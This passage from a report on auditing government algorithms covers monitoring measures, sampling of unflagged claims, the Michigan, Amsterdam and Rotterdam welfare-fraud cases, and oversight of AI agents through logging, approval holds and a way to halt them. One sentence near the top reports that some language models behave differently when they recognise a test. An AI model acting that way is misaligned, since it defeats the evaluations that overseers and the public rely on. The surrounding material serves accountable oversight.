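A vendor may also update the model without telling the agency. Days after The Markup's investigation, reporters from THE CITY asked the New York chatbot a reader's question twice in identical words. Both answers were very different from the one the reader had received, and one contained a disclaimer they had not seen before. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system but could not be sure. Repeated runs help to distinguish an update from ordinary variation. At the rate Yorke measured, an agency that reruns 1,200 cases on an unchanged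 model should expect about 33 labels to change. If 100 changed, the agency would have good reason to ask the vendor about an update.

Some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results may not carry over to real use.

### Time and money

Probing is often the cheapest control to start. The Markup's reporters needed only a public website. Most of the cost is paying people who know the law well enough to write the correct answers. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes for each case, 300 cases take 75 hours. The office can reuse the cases but has to update the answers when the rules change.

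A program can compare numerical scores with the expected ones in seconds, but written answers take longer to score. Asking 300 questions five times each produces 1,500 answers, and a person who spends one minute on each needs 25 hours to score them after every update. A second language model can do the first round of scoring, but staff should check a sample of the answers it passes as well as those it fails, since two models can make the same mistake. The office can also save time by running a small set of questions every week and the full set only after a known change or an unexpected result.

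Tests that involve people's bodies or identities cost much more. The Home Office commissioned the facial recognition testing in winter 2023 and published the results two years later. The laboratory could reuse photographs that London's police had collected in 2022 with the volunteers' consent. An agency without such a collection would have to recruit its own volunteers, and it would need enough people in each small group to detect differences between groups.

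## Monitoring outputs in use

Real cases do not come with correct answers, so output monitoring needs a way to find some of those answers and a person with the power to act on them.

### Logs, measures and alarm limits

The housing office first decides what to log. Its contract already secures the time, inputs, score, version and case number. Monitoring also requires a record of what the caseworker did and why, what the document check found and how any appeal ended. The log should name the person who took each step, or show that the program took it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, such as these, and records about it, such as risk assessments and staff manuals. An investigator who has only the log can see what the system did but not what the office intended.

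Before launch, the office picks a few measures and sets a limit for each. If it waits for the first results, it will be tempted to set limits that those results fall just within. Official guidance will give it little help with these choices. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they expect testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

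Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year, or about 830 a month, and expects to flag 5 per cent of them, which is about 42 a month. Chance alone makes that number vary, with a standard deviation of

√(830 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.3

An alarm set at two standard deviations (fewer than 29 flags or more than 54) will go off about once every two years even if the system has not changed. At three standard deviations (fewer than 23 or more than 60), false alarms drop to about one every thirty years, but real changes take longer to notice. If the true rate rose to 7 per cent, the narrow limits would catch the change in the first month about two times in three, and the wide limits little more than one time in three. The narrow limits are better when a false alarm takes only a morning to deal with.

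The number of flags does not show whether they are right, so the office needs other measures too. These limits are examples:

| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in a month | Fewer than 29 or more than 54 | The system's manager investigates within a week |
| Flags that the document check confirms | Below 12 per cent in a quarter | The manager reports to the head of benefits |
| Wrong flags, by group | One group's rate is 1.25 times another's, and chance is an unlikely explanation | The head of benefits decides within two weeks whether to suspend |
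| Appeals that succeed | More than half, once 20 have been decided | The head of benefits suspends the system the same day |

The person who can suspend the system should have that power in writing and a deputy to cover holidays, and should not receive a bonus that depends on savings from the system. The office also needs a plan for working without the system, because otherwise the head of benefits will find reasons to keep it running.

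### The errors in unflagged files

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims come from ineligible people. The system flags 500 claims, and document checks confirm that 100 of those come from ineligible people.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The office can calculate the system's precision, the share of flags that are correct, as 100 ÷ 500, or 20 per cent. It cannot fill in the second row, because nobody checked those claims. The office cannot distinguish the 100 ineligible people in that row from the 9,400 eligible ones, so it does not know that the system misses half of the ineligible people. An overall accuracy figure would not help, because this system classifies 95 per cent of claims correctly, while one that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

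To estimate the missed cases, the office draws unflagged files at random and has a caseworker make a full decision on each, with documents. The caseworker should not see the system's score. In a sample of 300, the office would expect to find about three ineligible claims (300 × 100 ÷ 9,500 = 3.2), with a 4 per cent chance of finding none.

Three finds give an estimate of 95 missed cases, but the true number could plausibly be between 20 and 275, so the system may be catching anywhere from about a quarter to more than four fifths of ineligible claims. A sample of 1,200 with 12 finds would narrow the range to between about 50 and 165. The office can combine samples from several years if the system and the applicants have not changed much.

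An office with a language model may want to save time by reviewing only the outputs in which the model's confidence appears low. Yorke tested such a rule on the eight configurations described earlier, referring an output for review whenever a probability extracted from the model's reply fell below 0.99. The share referred ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent, although the configurations were about equally accurate. Part of this variation may come from the extraction method, which sometimes read the probability at a point before the final answer. Whatever the cause, the number of outputs referred is a poor guide to how many are wrong, so the office still needs to review a random sample.

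### Groups and appeals

Average results can hide a system's bad treatment of one group, so the office repeats its calculations separately by sex, age, nationality and any other trait it may lawfully record. These checks are needed even if the system was tested before launch. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, said that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred.

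Appeals give the office correct answers without it having to pay for the investigation. But people who appeal tend to have stronger cases, more time or a lawyer, so a high reversal rate among them doesn't give the error rate for everyone. A low number of appeals is even weaker evidence of the error rate, since people cannot challenge a decision they never heard about. Along with reversals, the office should track how many affected people appeal, how many letters come back undelivered and how many people never reply.

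### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used human-written rules to decide unemployment fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by claimants, describes how it worked. The program compared benefit records with wages that employers had reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the program spread that total evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.

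Claimants were treated as guilty of deliberate fraud by default if they did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, or if they denied giving false information but ticked "I needed the money" as their reason for claiming. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

The best-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. The agency's director, Dale (2023), was still citing it seven years later. The completed review was larger and gave a lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the claimant had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

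| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency overturned 43,928 findings and refunded more than $20.8 million, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

A reversal meant that the agency could not support its finding of fraud, but the claimant could still owe money. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but without intending fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, so the 85 per cent partly reflects that decision. In a batch of 28,000 cases, averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals made by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment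 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The errors ran for 22 months, mainly because the people who could have reported them did not know they had been accused. MiDAS examined claims going back six years, and the agency wrote to former claimants at whatever address it had. Emails told people to check their online accounts without mentioning fraud. When letters came back undelivered, the agency did not update its records, and the program kept sending letters to the same addresses. Failure to respond then led to a fraud finding, which looked like a solved case in the agency's figures.

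The next notice gave people 30 days to appeal. It did not say why the agency thought they had lied, or that the agency could accept late appeals for good cause. Many learned of the debt only after the deadline, and the agency then took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Only 4,955 cases from the period were resolved on appeal, about 7 per cent of the total.

Even those few appeals should have been a warning. The state auditor found that judges had affirmed fraud in only 8 per cent of them, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of all unemployment appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. Meanwhile, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million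 in 2016. A manager who watched only revenue and the number of fraud findings would have thought the system was working well.

The agency had also weakened the check that its own staff might have provided. A contractor recommended automation partly because staff considered fraud findings too punitive and were reluctant to make them. When staff did decide cases, they used the same logic trees as the program. It is disputed how often they were involved. The agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of the findings potentially came from what the claimants' lawyers called auto-adjudication, while its own review attributed 64 per cent of the cases to the computer. The two figures use different definitions, and a staff member could appear in a case history just for clicking a button to record that no reply had come.

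Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August. In November, the US Department of Labor reported that the practice had broken federal law. The agency's supervisors later won a separate lawsuit because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Michigan began a $78 million replacement of the system in 2022.

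### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam measured its welfare model much more carefully and stopped it within months. Smart Check scored welfare applications on 15 features and sent those scoring above 0.56 to investigators. Caseworkers had previously chosen which applications to send. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, tested the model with the city's cooperation for its technical audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

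The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the group's flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
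| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. A model generally cannot equalise all four measures when groups differ in how often they need investigation. The city chose the third because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

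The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It then retrained the model, reweighting past cases by the applicant's nationality and the result of the investigation. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared, and in an internal test the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, said that the model treated almost all groups more equally than the existing process did.

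A live pilot followed in 2023, running from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports and from April to July according to the register. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found more wrong flags among parents, a group the city had not examined. The model increased the number of investigations but was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

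The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data but was too low for applicants in general. More than half of the past cases used in training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of applicants. Raising the threshold might have fixed this. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, a gap of this size between the sexes would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

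The project team wanted another 12 months of testing. Its manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The model's poor performance was reason enough in any case, because the city had little to gain from investigating more people without finding problems more often.

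Stopping the model did not make the process fair, since the work returned to the caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured. It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with the caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, which made comparison impossible. An agency planning a pilot can make sure it has a comparison by sending a random share of applications to caseworkers alone.

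### A person checking each output

Amsterdam promised in its register entry that staff would check every flag and be trained not to rely too much on the model. Many governments treat such checks as their main safeguard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that this safeguard is unreliable.

Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can satisfy this restriction by having somebody press a button. Other policies leave the final decision to a person, and seven require that person's role to be "meaningful". Green objects to all of these policies because people tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and explicit instructions to verify it. When people overrule the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London considered live facial recognition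 matches correct at three times the actual rate, while US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong advice.

Green adds that the requirement does harm by reassuring the public about systems that should not be in use and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to catch its mistake. Green would instead require an agency to justify the system in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and to win public approval before using it.

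The main reply comes from child protection, where De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found staff correcting some of a tool's errors. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment. For some families, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. Children in that group had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The workers did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better with it than the algorithm would have done alone.

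This is strong evidence that a score can help professionals. It bears less directly on Green's claim, because the trial compared workers with and without the tool and did not test whether they noticed its errors. An algorithm-only group would have been illegal and impractical, so its results were estimated statistically. The study is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer. The conditions were unusually good. Unlike a caseworker who must clear 60 flags alone by Friday, the workers could choose whether to consult the score, had information it lacked, and discussed each case together.

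Other evidence is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that the first randomised trial found no effect, that some judges outperform the algorithm, and that much of the research is of poor quality. In Michigan, findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be reversed as those the computer made alone, but 44 per cent of them were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the lower reversal rate may not be due to the investigators.

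An office can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors without settling the general dispute. If it slips 50 outputs that it knows are wrong into the normal work and staff catch 30, their true detection rate is probably between 45 and 74 per cent, and the office should plan for the mistakes they miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also using known-wrong cases in training, and lists other conditions for a real check: reviewers know they may overrule the system, have the relevant information in front of them, and are not penalised in their performance figures for taking the time. It also describes judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, so the office should repeat the measurement.

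### When the output is an action

A wrong score has no effect until a caseworker acts on it, but if an AI agent writes to Dana's employer about suspected fraud, the harm is done before anyone checks a sample of the log. Errors also add up across steps. If an agent takes 12 steps on each claim, and each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, about 11 per cent of claims will contain at least one wrong step.

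Monitoring therefore has to begin before the agent acts. The office can let the agent read the payroll register freely while recording each lookup, hold its letters until a caseworker approves them, and give it no technical means of stopping a payment. The office also needs a way to halt the agent partway through a case and see which steps it has already taken.

Few public bodies seem organised to monitor AI outputs in use. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The agencies' data protection and security units became involved in response to events, such as a new project or a new type of data, and generally ended their involvement after giving approval. Few of the organisations had logging or oversight rules specific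 to AI, and only one interviewee knew of an AI governance body with formal authority. Some project teams trimmed their plans before showing them to the compliance units, whose approval could take many rounds.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents make three existing problems worse: oversight has to be continuous, overseers must understand both the technology and the work, and departments must coordinate because one agent may use several departments' databases. They propose moving much of the daily supervision to the staff whose work the agent supports, with some central control. But the interviewees said these staff had heavy workloads and few digital skills, so the proposal depends on giving them time and training. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest separate tools for technical teams and subject experts, designed with the officials who will use them, and a manual fallback for steps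 that old systems do not record.

The interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are, because there were only six and all the participants were recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated. The officials mostly described how their agencies govern ordinary digital projects, so the conclusions about AI agents are predictions.

Software developers have more experience with agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, including 12 from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers restricted agents in advance, planned tasks with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. These were experienced users in well-resourced organisations, and a benefits office will probably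 find the work harder. It also has no automatic test for whether a letter to an employer was justified.

### Side effects of record-keeping

A detailed log of the system also records information about claimants and caseworkers. The entry for Dana's claim contains her income and addresses. It also shows which caseworker handled the claim, how long that took and whether the caseworker disagreed with the score. A manager could use these records to rank caseworkers by speed, which would discourage them from overruling scores.

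Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for the wider effect, in which an organisation rearranges its work to make it easier to record and people then adapt to the recording. Their survey of 100 practitioners found widespread record-keeping, tension between internal and external demands, and employees who resisted the practices. In the housing office, caseworkers who must choose a reason from a menu each time they overrule a flag may pick the first item or stop overruling flags, which would leave a log that is complete but misleading.

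The office can reduce these effects by asking for a written reason only in a random sample of cases, and by telling staff in writing what managers may use the log for. It should also set a deletion date that leaves enough time for appeals, and record who opens the log, because a file with every applicant's income is a target for theft.

### Running costs

Storing 10,000 entries a year costs very little, so most of the expense is staff time. If a full decision takes an hour, the sample of 300 unflagged claims takes 300 hours. One day a month to review the measures and alarms adds about 100 hours, and half an hour on each of 100 appeals adds 50. The total of 450 hours is roughly a quarter of a full-time post. A sample of 1,200 would raise the total to 1,350 hours. Reviewing a language model's case summaries may take longer per output than checking a score, because the reviewer has to read the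 whole file to notice what the summary left out.

The checks also burden applicants. About 297 of the 300 people sampled will have to produce documents even though they are eligible, and the office should not delay their payments while it checks.

Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, but the estimate covers the whole project, not just monitoring. In Michigan, where monitoring came too late, reviewing 62,784 old findings would take more than 31,000 hours at only half an hour a case, before any refunds.

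## Choosing a combination within a budget

At the housing office, monitoring alone would take 450 hours a year, so the office cannot also carry out full versions of the other three controls. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model is unusually good evidence of what each control adds, because journalists obtained its code, model file and training data and could run test cases through it.

### What each kind of access revealed in Rotterdam

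From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model took 315 facts about each person, passed them through 500 decision trees and produced a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated up to 6,000 people a year, about 1,000 of whom the model had flagged, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023).

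Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED spent nearly two years getting the material, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access. The city first released the code used to train the model, a list of variables and its own evaluations, and later the model file. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but accidentally left real rows of it, without names, in the source code of a page of charts.

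The reporters learned from the code and documents what the city fed into the model. Fifty-four of the variables came from caseworkers' subjective judgements. The program turned any general comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The code also included a script to test whether the model flagged people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The city had never run it, though an official said similar tests had found some groups overrepresented. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

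The reporters needed the model file to find out how much a trait raised someone's score. They made copies of the data in which everyone had the same value for one trait, ran them through the model and compared the scores. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Parents were overrepresented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but giving everyone one child and changing nothing else produced a factor of only 1.09. So much of the difference probably came from facts that tend to accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship.

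The training data covered 12,707 people, of whom only 52 were under 27. A representative set would have included about 880. Age affected the score more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. Probing could reveal the high scores, but the reporters needed the data to see how little evidence supported them. They also used the data to make their tests realistic. Using the data and the code, they found more than 130 dependencies between variables. For example, a person recorded as having no children cannot also be recorded as having two. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recommends considering model access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose.

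Rotterdam withheld the labels, which recorded whether each person had broken the rules. Without them, the reporters could not compare error rates between groups, or tell whether parents and young people really broke the rules more often. Output monitoring could have shown this, because the city also investigated some people at random and knew the results.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Random checks found a violation in about 21 per cent of cases, so if "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model's rate was about 32 per cent. That is better than the "essentially random guessing" that one AI ethicist saw in the city's accuracy curve, but about two thirds of the people investigated would still have broken no rule.

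Rotterdam's audit office found problems that a reviewer could not see in the code, model or data. According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a summary of its 2021 report, nobody had final responsibility for the city's algorithms, and the city did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. Rotterdam suspended the model that year and later selected people at random. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) points out that the public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after its launch.

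### Which control finds which fault

The ratings below are judgements based on cases such as Rotterdam, Robodebt and MiDAS, since nobody has measured these detection rates. They apply to a reviewer who has the access listed near the bottom of the table.

| | Source code review | Data review | Response probing | Output monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding error** | Likely: the faulty line is there to read | Unlikely: the records are correct | Likely: ordinary cases expose a common error, though a rare one needs a chosen case | Possible: checked files may show a pattern |
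| **Unlawful rule** | Likely, if a lawyer compares the code with the law | Possible: a figure may cover the wrong period | Possible: the expected answers must come from the law, not the manual | Possible: appeals may expose it, but late |
| **Unrepresentative training data** | Unlikely: the code does not contain the records | Likely: a comparison with applicants shows who is missing | Possible: odd scores for one group are a hint | Possible: that group may have more errors |
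| **Wrong label** | Unlikely: the program treats every label as correct | Likely: caseworkers can judge a sample again | Unlikely: a risk score has no obvious right answer | Possible: full decisions on sampled files may disagree with the scores |
| **Corrupted input feed** | Unlikely: the code has not changed | Likely: new entries differ from earlier ones | Unlikely: invented cases bypass the feed | Possible: the number of flags may jump |
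| **Unequal error rates** | Unlikely: they depend on who applies | Possible: stand-ins for protected traits are a warning | Possible: paired cases miss indirect effects | Likely, if staff also check unflagged files |
| **Silent vendor update** | Unlikely: the vendor's code is out of reach | Unlikely: the inputs are the same | Likely: repeated cases get new answers | Possible: only a large change triggers an alarm |
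| **Misuse of a sound score** | Unlikely: it happens outside the program | Unlikely: the data are sound | Unlikely: most tests end at the score | Likely, if the log records what staff did |
| **Access** | Code, settings and a copy that runs | Individual records and saved inputs | A way to submit cases | Logs and the results of checks |
| **Skills** | Programmer, with a lawyer or caseworker | Data analyst, caseworker and privacy officer | Someone who knows the right answers | Caseworkers, and a manager who can suspend the system |
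| **Timing** | Before launch and after code changes | Training data for each version; inputs every day | Before launch, after changes and on a schedule | From the first day of use |
| **Cost** | Mostly one-off | One-off for training data, continuing for inputs | One-off to write cases, continuing to run them | Continuing |

Even a lawyer may check the code against a law that is itself invalid. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*). A program could have followed that legislation perfectly and still violated that right. Agencies also often do not involve lawyers. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) analysed three government algorithms and found that developers tended to leave out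 legal experts and policy advisers.

### When two controls miss the same faults

Suppose source code review catches 60 per cent of a type of fault and response probing catches 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, probing also catches half of the faults that the code reviewer missed:

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80

Code review and response probing together catch 80 per cent of faults. If probing finds only faults that the code reviewer has already found, the combined rate stays at 60 per cent, the same as code review alone. If probing finds every fault that the reviewer missed, the combined rate is 100 per cent.

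At the housing office, the misses would probably overlap if both teams relied on the same manual. Suppose the manual misstates the law, and this causes 30 of every 100 faults. The code reviewer compares the program with the manual, and the tester takes the expected answers from it, so both miss all 30. Of the other 70 faults, the reviewer finds 60 and the tester finds 50, so their individual rates are still 60 and 50 per cent. Even if their misses among those 70 are independent, both will miss about 3 (10 × 20 ÷ 70), so together they catch about 67 faults instead of 80. The office could catch more by having the tester take the expected answers from the law instead of the manual.

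Two language models can also miss the same problems when one checks the other's answers, since the eight configurations that Yorke tested agreed with one another more often than with the human coders.

An office can estimate the overlap by planting 20 faults in a copy of its system and having the two teams search separately. If one team finds 12, the other finds 10 and their findings are independent, they should have about 6 in common and find about 16 between them. If they have 10 in common, they have found only 12 between them, and the second team added nothing. Twenty faults give only a rough estimate, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

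### Sixty staff-days at the housing office

Suppose the office has 60 staff-days of 7.5 hours each, or 450 hours, for all four controls in the system's first year. Every hour costs the same whoever works it. The office handles 10,000 claims and decides 100 appeals a year. A full decision on a claim takes an hour, and writing a test case takes 15 minutes.

In one version, the office wrote the system itself. The program has 5,000 lines, 20 input fields and 120 written rules, but no trained model. The office has all the code and logs.

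In the other version, the office buys access to a language model that reads each application and recommends whether to check it. The office's own program has 500 lines of code. The vendor updates the model twice a year and provides logs and a free test environment, but the contract gives no access to the model's code, weights or training data.

| Control | In-house rules | Bought language model |
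|---|---|---|
| Source code review | **20 days.** Two people read the program together at 200 lines an hour (50 hours), match each rule to the code at half an hour a rule (60), then build the program and rerun closed claims (40) | **2 days.** Two people read the office's program at the same speed (5 hours) and compare the model's instructions with the policy (10) |
| Data review | **10 days.** Write input checks at 1.5 hours a field (30 hours), check 60 payroll matches at half an hour each (30) and look into 60 alerts at 15 minutes each (15) | **6 days.** Check that 120 applications reached the model complete and readable, at 15 minutes each (30 hours), and check the policy documents every month (15) |
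| Response probing | **6 days.** Write 120 cases (30 hours), run them and trace failures (15) | **22 days.** Write 240 cases (60 hours), score five answers to each at launch and after both updates, at a minute an answer (60), score 30 answers a week for 50 weeks (25) and trace failures (20) |
| Output monitoring | **24 days.** Make full decisions on 100 unflagged claims (100 hours), read the appeals at half an hour each (50) and review the measures for 2.5 hours a month (30) | **30 days.** Do the same work (180 hours) and compare 90 of the model's recommendations with the files at half an hour each (45) |
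| **Total** | **60 days** | **60 days** |

When reviewing its own system, the office spends half the budget on code and inputs because it can examine both directly. For the bought model, it spends 52 of the 60 days on probing and monitoring. Without a test environment in the contract, the office would have to move most of the 22 probing days elsewhere or reconsider the purchase.

The sample of unflagged claims is the weakest part of both plans. If the system missed half of the ineligible claims, as in the earlier monitoring example, the office would expect to find only one missed claim in 100 files, and would find none about a third of the time. Checking 300 files instead would take another 200 hours, more than the in-house code review.

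The in-house plan takes less time after the first year. If a tenth of the code changes, code review might take 30 hours instead of 150, and the office could use the 120 hours saved to increase the number of unflagged claims it checks from 100 to 220. With the bought model, the office can reuse its test cases, which saves at most 60 hours, but it has to score new answers every time the vendor updates the model.

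These plans leave out contract negotiations and legal advice, and different assumptions would change the split. Reading a 20,000-line program would take two people 200 hours, so the office should read only the parts that can change a result. If the office had trained its own model, it would also need time to review the training data. Some of that review is quick. For example, Rotterdam could have found that young people were missing from its training data by comparing the ages in the data with those of all recipients.

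### A few systems in depth or many lightly

Many agencies have more systems than they can examine closely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that organisations often rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and proposes a standard procedure so that auditors can cover more of them consistently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. If each review took 60 staff-days, reviewing the high-impact uses in one year would require about 120 full-time staff, each working 220 days. Reviewing every use would require almost 1,000.

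Deep reviews find problems that a quick check can miss. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined five years of data from Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a search platform bought from a vendor to shortlist candidates for employers. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, so a simple comparison would have found nothing wrong. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women were 79 per cent as likely as men to be shortlisted, just below the 80 per cent that US auditors commonly use as a warning level. The data also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The audit could not trace the cause of every disparity, partly because the vendor kept its matching method secret and staff did not record their search terms.

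The Netherlands Court of Audit also found serious problems by looking closely at a few systems. Only three of the nine government algorithms it audited met all its basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over performance, possible bias and the risk of data leaks.

Light checks, by contrast, can become mere paperwork. New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study in which only 5 per cent of the employers covered had published one. Of the published audits, 96 per cent reported passing results, perhaps because employers with worse results did not publish theirs. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting Rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025) reports that city staff did not always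 follow the rules on algorithms, so it was not always clear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks.

An agency needs light checks to know which few systems deserve a deep review. It may not even have a complete list of its algorithms, as Rotterdam did not in 2021. Nor can it just choose the most technically advanced systems, because simple algorithms can have equally serious consequences, as the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* points out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a formula that selected students whose grants might be improper, using only their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The formula multiplied the score by 1.2 for students on a lower-level vocational course, which a reviewer could spot in minutes. A student on a higher professional course with a score of 70 was "high risk", but the same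 student on the vocational course would have scored 84 and been "very high risk".

Deeper checks can also make the overall results less reliable if they leave too little time for other cases. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) found this in tests of AI-written programs for computer-aided design, where no single depth was best in every setting. Government systems differ too much from design programs for the paper's numbers to apply, but the housing office faces a similar choice between asking 240 questions five times each and 1,200 questions once each.

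A deep review is better value when many people depend on the same system. Caputo argues that agencies can often reuse an evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If ten housing offices use the same product in the same configuration, they can share most of the testing. Each office still has to check its own inputs and how its staff use the results.

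Rotterdam's consultants proposed a combination of light and deep checks in July 2021. Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021), in *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*, set out three questions for the person responsible for each algorithm:

- Is it impossible to explain fully and briefly to an average resident how the algorithm works?
- Does the city act on the result without a human assessment?
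- Could its use conceivably lead the city to treat a person or business unjustly?

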